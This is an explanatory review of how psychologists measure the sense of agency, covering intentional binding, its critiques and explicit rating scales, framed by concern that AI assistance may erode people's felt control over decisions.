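# Measuring the loss of felt human agency as AI systems take over decisions

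## What it means to feel in control, and how that differs from being in control

The sense of agency, or felt agency, is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten feels, without thinking about it, that they made the light come on. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this experience mostly in laboratories, with people who press a key and hear a tone. It also matters outside the laboratory because machines now perform parts of many tasks that people used to perform whole, and a person who does less of a task may have a weaker sense of having caused the result.

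A person asks an AI assistant to arrange a business trip. The assistant compares flights and hotels, drafts an itinerary and shows it above an "Approve" button. The person reads for twenty seconds and clicks. The assistant books everything, and a week later the person misses a meeting because the connection was too short. The person decided to go and to take this itinerary, but never weighed the short connection against a longer one. Their only physical action in approving the trip was the click. Nothing would have been booked without it, so in one sense they caused all of it, though nearly every detail of the trip came from the assistant.

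The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard uses a similar example, a click on a travel website that sets up an overseas trip, to show how a simple movement can serve a complex goal. Haggard writes in *Sense of Agency* (2026) that few experiments have studied such actions. In the standard laboratory task, the participant's key press is the only cause of a tone, so there is no question of who contributed what.

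### The feeling and the judgement

Haggard distinguishes the experience of agency from the facts about who did what and from people's judgements about those facts. The distinction is necessary because the experience can be wrong in both directions. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which follows damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, reach for objects in front of them and experience the movement as involuntary. Some patients with psychosis make the opposite error and feel that their thoughts control events they have no influence over.

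In *The experience of agency*, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) restate their earlier distinction between two layers of that experience. The *feeling of agency* is an automatic sense, requiring no concepts or reflection, of whether one is the agent. The *judgement of agency* is a belief about who was responsible for the action. It usually builds on the feeling but also draws on context, background knowledge and social norms ("I was the only person in the room, so it must have been me").

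The comparator model is the best-known account of where the feeling of control comes from. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to an internal model, which predicts what the movement will look and feel like. The brain then compares this prediction with sensory feedback. People feel that they caused the movement when the two match, and that something else caused it when they don't.

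An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner shows that the model cannot fully explain the feeling of control. Participants stood in front of a mirror with a smock over their arms while an experimenter's arms made gestures where their own would have been. Participants who heard the instruction for each gesture reported more control over the arms than those who heard nothing. Their own arms never moved, so there was no motor command to produce a detailed prediction of the gestures. Synofzik and colleagues conclude that the brain combines several cues and weights each by its reliability. Motor predictions normally dominate because they are fast and precise. When they are weak or missing, prior thoughts, visible results and general beliefs count for more.

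Clicking the button gives the traveller good motor evidence about the click, but almost none about the bookings, which software completes somewhere else a minute later. If asked "did you arrange this trip?", the traveller will presumably answer from beliefs about what assistants do and what approving means. So a person can have a normal feeling of agency over the button but a shaky judgement of agency over the trip.

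People rarely notice the feeling of agency while things go well. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that they notice it most when an action goes wrong, and that the failure then weakens it. Researchers therefore try to measure the feeling indirectly, usually through how people perceive the timing of an action and its outcome (an effect called intentional binding). They measure the judgement of agency by asking people about it.

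### Agency over the decision, the action and the outcome

The distinction between feeling and judgement concerns how a person registers agency. A separate distinction concerns what the agency is over. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides voluntary behaviour into a chain of decision, action and outcome, with a kind of agency for each link:

- *Decision agency* is the experience of forming and committing to a choice of one's own, even if no movement follows. Typical statements are "I chose this option" and "I deliberately refrained from acting".
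- *Action agency* is the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement, as in "I controlled how my hand moved".
- *Outcome agency* is the experience of causing an effect in the world, as in "I made the light turn on".

Decision, action and outcome agency normally rise and fall together, so people don't separate them in everyday speech. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes how each could fail alone. Suppose an experimenter tells a participant to take object A, and the participant grasps it and gets the intended result. Action and outcome agency may both stay high, but decision agency is low because the experimenter made the choice. Now suppose the participant picks A freely in virtual reality, but software corrects the path of the virtual hand. The decision still feels like the participant's own, but the movement feels less so. Finally, if the participant chooses and moves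 without interference but something unconnected determines the result, only outcome agency is impaired. These cases are easy to recognise, but they are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

The traveller's situation is closest to the case in which the decision fails. Their action agency is intact, though the action was only a click, and the trip followed from it, but they had little part in forming the plan. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* distinguishes who pressed the button from who formed the intention, and argues that generative AI mostly intervenes in forming the intention, by selecting which options stand out and how the trade-offs appear. This is difficult to study with standard instruments, which would measure the traveller's sense of control over the click but capture little about their part in the plan. Kong's survey of the field finds that research on outcome agency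 dominates and research on decision agency is "almost absent".

Decision agency itself has several parts. Toida notes that "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided" are three different beliefs. The traveller could hold the first two but reject the third.

Carrying out a decision also matters to agency, so people may lose some agency when they delegate the execution, even if they still make the choice. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, found a number of papers suggesting that people have less agency when they take part in a decision but don't carry it out. In work on people in supported living, for example, doing things for oneself supported both agency and the sense of self.

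### What felt agency is easily confused with

*Actual control* is how far a person's choices affect the outcome, whatever the person feels. If a lamp lights nine times out of ten when somebody presses a switch, and also nine times out of ten when nobody does, pressing the switch gives no control over the lamp, even if the person strongly feels that it does. For tasks that people share with software, *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026), a framework for educational technology, provides more practical questions: who can initiate, veto or override, and who chooses among the options and with what information. The traveller had real control because they could veto the itinerary. How much control that gave them depends on whether they would have recognised a bad itinerary in twenty seconds, and they did not recognise this one.

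*Felt responsibility* is how responsible a person feels for an outcome, which can differ sharply from how responsible other people hold them. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review of the field, notes that the human supervisor is held responsible for failures in semi-automated systems. Haggard describes a guilty verdict as a third-person judgement of agency, which may contradict the defendant's own account. The traveller's employer may blame the traveller, who blames the assistant, but neither reaction establishes how much control the traveller had.

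*Autonomy* is a broader concept. Kong uses the word for both the experience of authorship over one's decisions and the capacity to form and commit to intentions that are one's own. Only the experience is part of felt agency, because a person could lose the capacity without noticing. The human-computer interaction review adds identity, meaning whether an outcome fits the person's values and sense of self. A booking tool could match a traveller's values in every detail and still leave them nothing to do.

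In experiments, the confusion that matters most is between the sense of agency and skill or good performance. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, report that people who reach their goal feel a strong sense of agency even when the details of the movement did not match their predictions. People seem to treat success as evidence that they caused the result. A machine that improves the result without their noticing could therefore raise their felt agency while reducing their part in producing it, and an experiment that changes the amount of assistance will often change the success rate too.

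### Four combinations of feeling and control

Because people's feeling of control doesn't always match their actual control, there are four possible situations. Wegner described a version of these in a lecture covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, based on whether a person is doing something and whether they feel they are doing it. The version below replaces "doing" with actual control, so that it applies to tasks that people share with machines. Both actual control and the feeling of control are matters of degree.

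| | High felt agency | Low felt agency |
|---|---|---|
| **High actual control** | A driver steers a car by hand | A person makes the real choices beside an AI and credits the AI with the result |
| **Low actual control** | A host flips a light switch at the moment the Eiffel Tower lights up by itself | A passenger rides in a car that drives itself |

The feeling is accurate in the top left and bottom right cells. The Eiffel Tower example is Wegner's. An American couple in Paris knew that the tower's lights came on at exactly six, and the husband convinced their guests that he had lit it by flipping a switch at that moment. He knew he hadn't, whereas in an *illusion of control* the person is fooled too. Wegner and colleagues produced this illusion in an experiment they named "I Spy". A participant and a confederate of the experimenters moved one computer mouse together and stopped the pointer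 on an object whenever music played. In some trials, the confederate forced the stop on a particular object. Participants who had heard that object's name one or five seconds earlier felt more strongly that they had intended to stop there, while those who had heard it thirty seconds earlier did not. The participant had not caused the stop in any of these trials, so a well-timed thought was enough to produce some sense of having willed it.

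Ouija boards and dowsing rods are old examples of the top right cell, *unfelt control*, because people move them without feeling that they do. AI may provide a newer example. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that the more agency people perceive in an AI system, the less agency they tend to feel themselves, even when their actual control stays the same. It is a perspective article with no new data, so the strength of that claim depends on those earlier studies.

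A rating of felt agency measures how much control a person feels they have, so a researcher has to establish actual control separately, by varying what the person's choices can affect. This is easy in an experiment where pressing a key produces a tone, but much harder when the choice concerns a career or a vote.

### Levels of automation

Experiments on machines and felt agency usually compare levels of automation, meaning how many steps of a task the machine performs or how much of the control it has. In a flight-simulator experiment in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, the participant supervises an aircraft on a fixed route until another aircraft appears in the way. Avoiding it takes four steps: *detect* the conflict, *decide* on a new heading, *implement* the command by entering it with a scroll wheel, and *execute* it by pressing a button that engages the autopilot. Designers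 can hand any of these steps to the computer. An influential earlier model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) similarly separates gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

Wen and colleagues describe a single scale for driving automation, from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a human could. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver handles the rest, including watching the road. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, and the driver only has to respond when prompted to help. Wen and colleagues worry that drivers who feel no agency over a Level 2 car will behave as if it were a Level 3 car, which could lead to a crash.

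A single number, such as a count of automated steps, can hide differences that matter for agency. The traveller who clicked "Approve" kept the final step but left most of the deciding to the assistant. Another traveller might choose every flight and have the assistant make the bookings. The count could be similar for both, even though they hold nearly opposite positions in the chain of decision, action and outcome.

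### Why anyone would want an early measure

Most of this research began with questions about the mind or about the design of cockpits and cars. A newer reason for interest in it is *gradual disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, without any sudden seizure of power. The process could be hard to see, since people might grow richer in a booming economy while their say over its direction shrank. Kulveit and colleagues think that it could become effectively irreversible, so a warning would have to come early to be useful. Felt agency is a natural candidate for a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the harm does, because people might sense that their choices matter less while output and incomes still look healthy.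 Haggard also sees a link between empowerment, as social scientists use the word, and the most reflective part of the sense of agency, a person's sense of what they could achieve. But the indicator works only if people who lose control also feel that they are losing it (the bottom right cell of the table). If they still feel in control (the bottom left cell), their ratings will stay high as their control declines.

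## Measuring agency through the perceived timing of actions and outcomes

Direct questions measure people's judgement of agency, so researchers who want to measure the feeling itself usually use intentional binding, a small error in how people perceive timing. When someone presses a key and hears a tone a quarter of a second later, the press seems to have happened slightly later than it did and the tone slightly earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter than it was. Some researchers prefer the name "temporal binding" because they doubt that intention has much to do with it.

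### The original experiment

*Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) reported the effect in nine people. Each person watched an on-screen clock with a single hand that went round every 2.56 seconds, and reported where the clock hand had been when a particular event happened. The event was sometimes a key press, which participants made whenever they chose, and sometimes a twitch of the participant's hand, which the experimenters caused with a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. As a control, the experimenters also fired the magnet over a part of the brain where it produced a click but no movement.

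In some blocks of trials, the press, twitch or click happened alone. In others, a tone followed it after 250 milliseconds (ms), and participants judged the time of either the first event or the tone. The table gives the average shift in each event's perceived time, compared with when the same event happened alone.

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Change in the perceived gap |
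|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch caused by the magnet | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

A second experiment, with twelve new people, varied the delay before the tone. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone seemed to come 97 ms early at a delay of 250 ms, 35 ms early at 450 ms and 11 ms early at 650 ms. When the three delays came in random order, the shift was 32 ms at the shortest delay and disappeared at the longer ones. Binding was strongest when the tone came soon and at a predictable time.

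Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process for binding intentional actions to their effects. They only speculated that this binding reflects a normal sense of agency, but later researchers made it a standard implicit measure of agency.

The argument for doing so depends heavily on the twitch. A press and a twitch both move the hand, and the same tone follows both, so if the gap shrinks only after the press, intention looks like the cause. But the two movements also differed in predictability. People know when they are about to press a key, whereas the pulse came at a random moment between 2.5 and 8 seconds into the trial. Haggard and colleagues suggested that the surprise of an unexpected movement might explain why the gap grew after the twitch. Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021), in *Studying the sense of agency in the absence of motor movement*, point out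 that studies using magnetic stimulation are among the few to find that the gap grows so much after an involuntary movement. When a mechanical lever moves the person's finger instead, the gap usually still shrinks, though by less.

### The clock procedure

Most studies of binding still use a version of this clock, which psychologists call the Libet clock after Benjamin Libet, who used it to study when people become aware of their intentions. Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding*, ran the usual four blocks, with 30 trials in each:

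1. *Baseline action.* The participant presses a key at will and nothing follows. They report the clock time of the press.
2. *Baseline tone.* The computer plays a tone at a random moment. The participant reports the clock time of the tone.
3. *Operant action.* The participant presses the key, a tone follows after 250 ms, and they report the time of the press. ("Operant" means that the action produces something.)
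4. *Operant tone.* The events are the same as in the third block, but the participant reports the time of the tone.

The clock hand keeps turning for another 1 to 2.5 seconds. This extra time matters because Ivanof and colleagues cite an experiment in which the shift in the perceived time of the press disappeared when trials ended immediately after the tone.

The score comes from four simple formulas:

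- judgement error = reported time − actual time
- action binding = mean error in operant action − mean error in baseline action
- outcome binding = mean error in operant tone − mean error in baseline tone
- total binding = action binding − outcome binding

Action binding is normally positive, because the press moves later, and outcome binding is normally negative, because the tone moves earlier. Subtracting one from the other therefore adds up the sizes of the two shifts. A positive total means that the gap shrank and a negative total means that it grew. Here is an example with invented numbers:

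| | Baseline error | Operant error | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | −10 ms | +12 ms | +22 ms |
| Tone | +20 ms | −35 ms | −55 ms |

Total binding is 22 − (−55) = 77 ms. The true gap was 250 ms, so this participant placed the two events 173 ms apart, after correcting for their usual errors in reading the clock.

The baselines are necessary because those usual errors are large and vary between groups. In one experiment by Ivanof and colleagues, people who only pressed the key placed the press 8 ms too early on average. In a repeat with new people, the average was 39 ms too early. Action binding was nearly the same both times (27 and 30 ms) because subtracting the baseline errors removed the difference.

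Ivanof and colleagues found that the speed of the clock affects binding scores. In their repeat experiment, the perceived time of the tone shifted by 80 ms with a fast clock, 65 ms with the standard one and 32 ms with a slow one, although participants had the same control over the tone each time. Binding scores in milliseconds are therefore comparable only when they come from the same clock, and a study that reports 60 ms has not necessarily found less agency than one that reports 90 ms.

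A more serious problem is that the baseline blocks contain one event and the operant blocks contain two. Schwarz and Weller (2022), in *Distracted to a fault*, suspected that the second event distracts people from the one they are timing. They tested this by adding an irrelevant second event to the baseline blocks. Participants still pressed a key or heard a tone, but the clock hand also briefly changed colour, and they had to remember the colour. The experimenters told them that the colour change had nothing to do with their actions. Schwarz and Weller concluded that such distraction may account for much of the binding that the clock procedure finds, whether or not anyone acts. Cao (2024) reached a similar conclusion by measuring where on the screen people's attention went, and reproduced binding in a computer model from shifts of attention alone.

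Some participants may also report the wrong event. Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, ran an online clock experiment with 76 people. For 15 of them, the best explanation of their answers was that they occasionally gave the time of the tone when asked about the press, or the reverse. Across all participants, the estimated rate of these mistakes was about 4% of trials. With a 250 ms gap between press and tone, even that rate would shift the average reported time of each event 10 ms toward the other, adding 20 ms to total binding.

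### Estimating the gap directly

Instead of using the clock, experimenters can ask people to estimate the time between an action and its outcome. *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of ‘Intentional’ Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) used a typical version of this procedure. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone after a delay, and typed their estimate of the delay in milliseconds. The experimenters told them that the delay varied randomly and never exceeded a second. In the main trials it was always 150, 450 or 750 ms, but a practice round with ten different delays made it seem more varied.

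The error on each trial is:

- estimation error = estimated interval − actual interval

A negative error means that the person underestimated the gap, but this alone doesn't show binding. In one condition of *Revisiting the link between body and agency*, participants saw a hand that moved in step with their own. Their mean estimates were 145, 190 and 258 ms for true gaps of 100, 250 and 400 ms. The errors were +45, −60 and −142 ms, although nothing about the participants' agency changed from one gap to the next. People tend to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones, whether or not they feel they caused the outcome.

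Researchers deal with this by comparing two conditions at the same true gap:

- binding = mean estimate in the comparison condition − mean estimate in the action condition

When the displayed hand moved out of sync with the participant's own, the estimates were 164, 216 and 275 ms. The differences between the two conditions are 19, 26 and 17 ms, and they vary much less than the raw errors.

Interval estimation is faster than the clock method because people judge the whole gap between the press and the tone on each trial. Each condition needs only one block of trials, whereas the clock method needs separate blocks for the press, the tone and their baselines. Interval estimation also doesn't require people to watch a clock while they act, which would be awkward when the task itself requires them to look elsewhere.

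But an interval estimate is a single number, so it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or the outcome shifted. This matters because the two shifts don't always go together. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which action binding and outcome binding were uncorrelated. The paper associates action binding with planning and controlling the action, and outcome binding with predicting when the outcome will come. If a machine made an outcome less predictable without changing how people planned their actions, the clock method might show that outcome binding had changed more than action binding, whereas an interval estimate would only get longer.

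The two procedures also sometimes give conflicting results. According to earlier work cited by Kong and colleagues, longer delays reduce binding when it is measured with the clock but increase it when it is measured by interval estimation. Two studies don't fit this pattern. *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions* used interval estimation and found binding at 250 ms but not at 550 or 850 ms, while Tanaka used the clock and found more binding at 500 ms than at 250 ms.

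### Binding without an intention

If binding measures agency, it should be absent, or at least much weaker, when a person doesn't act. A 2012 study by Buehner, which Toida cites on how the interpretation of binding has changed, used a machine to test this. Participants had to press a button exactly when they expected a light to flash. In one condition, another light warned them that the flash was coming. In a second, they triggered the flash themselves by pressing a different button. In a third, a machine with a motorised lever pressed that button. The flash always came 500, 900 or 1,300 ms after the warning light or the press that triggered it, and people had many trials to learn the delay.

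People expected the flash earlier when a press caused it, whether their own or the machine's, than when it followed a warning light. In the first experiment, with 46 people, they responded on average 6 ms late after the warning light, 27 ms early after their own press and 36 ms early after the machine's. In the second, with 40 people, they were 11, 29 and 45 ms early, in the same order. Responses to their own press and the machine's did not differ reliably in either experiment. Nobody said afterwards that they had thought the machine had intentions. Buehner concluded that binding comes from believing that one event causes another, and that intentional action is one kind of cause. The study measured when people expected the flash rather than when they thought it had happened, so it isn't a direct repeat of the clock experiment.

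Experiments in virtual reality came closer to the usual procedure. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post from the research team, describes a condition in which volunteers kept their hand still while they saw a virtual hand press a button and felt the button touch their finger. The team found as much binding in this condition as with a real press, though there should have been less if binding needed an intention.

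The most direct test compares a participant's own key press with one in which somebody or something else moves the participant's finger. Kong and colleagues describe two earlier tests of this kind that used the clock. In 2015, Buehner repeated the 2002 experiment but replaced the magnetic pulse with a machine that pushed the key down under the participant's finger. Binding was weaker than for a voluntary press but still present. In 2019, Kirsch and colleagues made the passive movement as predictable as the voluntary one, and the difference in binding disappeared. Kong and colleagues object that the 2019 study used a single tone as its baseline, so the number of events still differed between baseline and test.

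Kong and colleagues tried to remove both problems. In every trial there were two events, and the disappearance of a cross on the screen signalled that the first was coming. The participant pressed a key, or the experimenter reached round the monitor and pressed the participant's finger onto it, or the computer presented an external event. A tone followed in the first experiment and a light bulb lit up in the second. Each experiment had 43 people. Their mean estimates of the gap, in milliseconds, were:

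| Outcome | Participant presses | Experimenter presses participant's finger | Two external events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 287 | 303 | 336 |
| Light | 245 | 238 | 274 |

Estimates were shorter for both kinds of press than for two external events. The difference relevant to agency is between the first two columns, and it is 17 ms in the expected direction for the tone and 7 ms in the opposite direction for the light. Kong and colleagues assessed these differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, here that intention shortens the gap and that it doesn't. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for the effect, a value below one third is substantial evidence against it, and values in between are inconclusive. The Bayes factor was 0.82 for the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 for the light, which is substantial evidence against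 an effect of intention.

The result is less conclusive than the title suggests. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected, and Kong and colleagues used a scale of 122.5 ms, the largest binding that an earlier study had reported. Their own check shows that the evidence against intention in the second experiment is substantial only if the expected effect has a scale of about 57 ms or more. The data rule out a large contribution from intention but not a small one. This still weakens the case for using binding to measure agency, because most of what binding measures would then be something else.

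### Binding as a guess about causes

The leading alternative explanation for binding comes from research on how the brain combines the senses. Kirsch and Kunde (2022), in *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, illustrate it with an apple that looks 45 mm wide but feels 50 mm wide in the hand. Someone who trusts both senses equally will perceive it as 47.5 mm wide. If they trust their eyes four times as much as their hand, they will perceive it as 46 mm. But the brain should average the two signals only if they come from the same apple, so it also has to estimate whether they belong together. Kirsch and Kunde argue that binding is the same kind of averaging applied to time, and that agency isn't needed to explain it.

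Tanaka tested a mathematical version of this idea, Bayesian causal inference. The brain receives a noisy signal of when the press happened and another of when the tone happened. It also has two expectations: how likely it is that the press caused the tone, and how soon a tone should follow if it did. If the brain infers that the press caused the tone, it pulls the two perceived times towards the expected gap. If it infers that they are unrelated, it leaves them alone. In symbols, the probability of each possible explanation is

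P(t_A, t_O, ξ | τ_A, τ_O) ∝ P(τ_A | t_A) × P(τ_O | t_O) × P(t_A, t_O | ξ) × P(ξ)

Here t_A and t_O are the real times of the action and the outcome, and τ_A and τ_O are the noisy signals of those times. The symbol ξ is 1 if the action caused the outcome and 0 if it didn't. The first two terms on the right describe how reliable the signals are, the third describes the expected timing, and the last is the belief that the action causes the outcome. None of the terms represents an intention or a feeling of control.

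Tanaka compared twelve models on the timing reports of the 76 people in the clock experiment. Eight were versions of causal inference, and these fitted 56 people best. The false-report model described earlier fitted 15 people best, and a model that averages whenever the gap is below a fixed limit fitted the other five. Models in which the brain always combines the two events, without inferring whether they are related, fitted nobody best. The estimated expected gap was close to zero for the group, so people seemed to assume that the effects of their actions would happen immediately.

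All of the presses in the experiment were voluntary, and none of the models had a separate term for intention. The good fit shows that causal belief and expected timing can explain binding after voluntary actions, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of intention. The comparisons with passive movement are still needed to test for one.

An earlier experiment also weakens the case that binding depends on the comparator model's motor predictions. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, had 24 people press a left or a right key. In one condition each key always produced its own tone, high or low, and in another either key could produce either tone. If binding came from a detailed motor prediction, the tone's perceived time should have shifted more when people knew which tone their press would produce, but the shift did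 not differ between the conditions.

### What a fall in binding under automation would mean

Some of the experiments in the next sections report that binding falls when a computer takes over part of a task. The usual interpretation is that people feel less agency. Causal inference allows at least two other interpretations, and simple arithmetic shows that they are all hard to tell apart.

When a person treats an outcome as caused by their press, and both the noise and the timing expectation follow bell curves, the perceived gap is a weighted average of the sensed gap and the expected gap. For example, with invented weights of two thirds for the sensed gap and one third for the expected gap, a person who senses a 250 ms gap but expects the outcome at once perceives a gap of about 167 ms, which is 83 ms shorter. If the person does so in 70% of trials and does not adjust the sensed times in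 the rest, the average shortening, or binding, is about 58 ms.

Now a computer takes over some of the work. In one case, the person comes to think that the computer often produces the outcome, and treats it as their own doing in only 35% of trials. Average binding halves to 29 ms. In another case, the person is as sure as before that their press causes the outcome, but has learned that the computer takes a moment to respond, so they expect a gap of 125 ms instead of none. The perceived gap in a causal trial then shrinks by 42 ms to 208 ms, and binding across all trials again averages 29 ms.

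In the first version, the person has changed their mind about who causes the outcome. This is close to what a researcher of agency wants to know, although it is a belief about causes and may be correct. In the second, the person has only learned that the software is slow. Either could produce the same score of 29 ms, and automation often changes timing and causation together.

### The case for intention

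Defenders of intentional binding accept that causal belief contributes to it, but claim that intention adds to the effect. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* supports this claim with an experiment on adults and children from about six years old. Participants judged the delay between a press and its outcome, both when they pressed and when they watched an experimenter press, and the delay between two unrelated events. Delays felt shortest after their own action, longer after the experimenter's, and longest between unrelated events. The odds of a higher estimate were 1.26 times as great when the experimenter caused the outcome as when the participant did.

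This pattern is consistent with a causal effect plus some effect of intention. But people who press a button themselves also know exactly when the press will happen and feel their finger move, while people who watch someone else do not. Kong and colleagues tried to remove these differences. *Intentional binding effect in children* reports a stricter contrast, using a new method that never asks people to judge an interval. The perceived gap before the outcome shrank after voluntary actions, but not after involuntary movements or a control beep. Passive movements did produce binding in other studies, so the result seems to depend heavily on how experimenters produce the involuntary movement and how they measure binding.

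Better evidence against a purely causal account comes from experiments in which a reliable cause fails to produce binding. Antusch and colleagues replaced the key press with a vibration under the participant's fingertip, followed 250 ms later by a tone. Each fingertip was always paired with the same tone, and the 22 participants learned the pairings beforehand. The perceived gap between touch and tone grew by 73 ms. In the group's earlier work with pairs of sounds, the perceived gap also grew, even when people were led to believe that the first sound caused the second. If causal belief were sufficient, the gap should have shrunk in both cases. Something about movement seems to matter, though it could be the sensation of moving or the ability to anticipate it rather than the intention to move.

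Even if intention does matter, binding may not be specific to one's own agency. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* found binding when people watched someone else's movements. It also found that brain regions associated with binding one's own actions responded to whether the other person's movement seemed intentional. On this evidence, binding depends on seeing an outcome as something somebody meant to cause. If people who work beside a machine think of it as acting intentionally, its actions could produce binding too, which would make binding harder to use as a measure of their own agency.

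*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex coincide with the subjective onset of movement intention in brain–machine interface-mediated actions* (2025) reports an experiment that separated intention from movement more cleanly than any key press can. A device detected one participant's intention to move from activity in the motor cortex and stimulated the muscles to carry the movement out, so the researchers could also trigger the movement when the participant hadn't intended it. Without the intention, the movement seemed to happen 171 ms later, but the perceived time of the tone that followed didn't change. The movement therefore seemed closer to the tone, the opposite of what one would expect if intention pulled the two together. The researchers conclude that intention binds to the movement itself. A result from a single participant is only suggestive, but it points to a limit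 of the usual measure, which begins at the key press and leaves out the intention behind it.

Another defence is to accept that binding measures causal belief and argue that agency is much the same thing. Legaspi and Toyoizumi's *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* does this by treating the sense of agency as confidence that one's action caused the outcome. The model reproduces both the shrinking of the perceived gap after voluntary presses and its stretching after magnetic stimulation. It predicts stretching whenever the sensed gap is shorter than the expected one. But Buehner's machine produced as much binding as people's own presses. People watching it were presumably confident that the lever caused the flash, but that gave them no reason to feel that they had caused it themselves. Confidence in a cause is a sense of agency only if the cause is one's own action, and a binding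 score doesn't identify whose action it was.

### How researchers can still use it

Binding remains useful as a narrower measure of how strongly people connect an action with what follows it. A change in the score can show that a new interface has weakened that connection if the delay, the clock and the predictability of both events stay the same. To attribute the change to agency, researchers also need a condition in which the same outcome follows a passive movement that is equally predictable and feels the same. If automation reduces binding equally for voluntary and passive presses, the cause is probably timing or attention. Agency becomes a much better explanation if binding falls only for voluntary presses. Asking participants what they think caused the outcome would help separate a change in causal belief from a change in expected delay. Their ratings cannot replace the passive condition,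 though, because they often don't match the binding scores.

The comparison works better for groups than for individuals. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* found that, in two datasets whose averages looked normal, 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other had a shift in the unexpected direction for either the action or the outcome. A score that has the wrong sign for so many people is a poor basis for saying that a particular pilot or clerk has lost agency. Whether a person's score is stable enough to track over time is a separate problem.

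Binding is also of limited use for studying decisions, and Toida notes that studies of choice have given mixed results. In one, people who had more options showed more binding. In another, having a choice of action raised people's ratings of agency but did not change binding.

Finally, the measure works only when the outcome closely follows the action. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* cites reports of binding at delays of more than a second, well beyond the quarter of a second in the original experiment. But the traveller who clicked "Approve" missed the meeting a week later, which is too long a delay for this measure.

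## Measuring agency by asking people

A researcher could ask the traveller, even a week later, whether they arranged the trip, and could ask about the decision as easily as about the click. Researchers use two main kinds of explicit measure. In a *trial rating*, participants answer a question about something that has just happened, either after each trial or at the end of a block. In a *general questionnaire*, they rate statements about how much control they usually have.

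### Ratings of a particular event

Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, used a typical trial rating. After a block of key presses and tones, participants answered the question "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" on a nine-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". In other experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement such as "I caused X" from 1 to 99.

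A longer version is the Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which psychologists developed for hypnosis. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* adapted it for any task a person has just finished. The scale has ten statements, including "I chose how to respond", and gives separate scores for involuntariness and effortlessness. Separate scores are useful for studying automation because software can make a task effortless for someone who still makes every choice in it.

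*The development of a sense of control scale* notes that experimenters have used very different ratings of control and rarely studied which work best. The wording matters because a person can give different answers about the same event depending on the question. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes Peter, a soldier in a firing squad where one rifle conventionally holds a blank. Peter knows that he pulled the trigger but may doubt that he killed the prisoner. If asked about control, choice and responsibility, he may say that he controlled his aim but did not choose the execution because he was under orders, and he may hold either himself or his commander responsible. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* gives the milder example of a person riding an unfamiliar bicycle, who knows that they are causing its movements but feels little control over them.

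In *Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs*, Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues tested how far people's answers to different questions about agency diverge. Participants either chose between two pie charts or had to take the one they were given. The computer then picked a coloured field from the chart at random, with larger fields more likely to be picked, and participants hoped for a particular colour. They rated their control over the outcome, its predictability and their responsibility for it. A participant given an almost entirely red chart could confidently predict red despite having had no choice of chart. The three ratings were only moderately correlated. Responsibility ratings varied most between people and depended least on the actual choices and probabilities.

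Choice does affect the other ratings. Weller (2020) notes that in most studies, people reported more agency when they could choose freely between actions. But an experiment with a single question about causing the outcome could still miss a large loss of decision agency, because the traveller could truthfully give the top rating for "I caused the booking".

### The Sense of Agency Scale

The best-known general questionnaire comes from Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*. They wrote 36 statements about control over one's body, mind and immediate surroundings, and gave them to 236 people from a student pool in Israel, who rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They kept 13 statements. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, found two groups:

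- *Sense of positive agency* has six items, including "I am in full control of what I do" and "The decision whether and when to act is within my hands".
- *Sense of negative agency* has seven, including "My actions just happen without my intention" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me".

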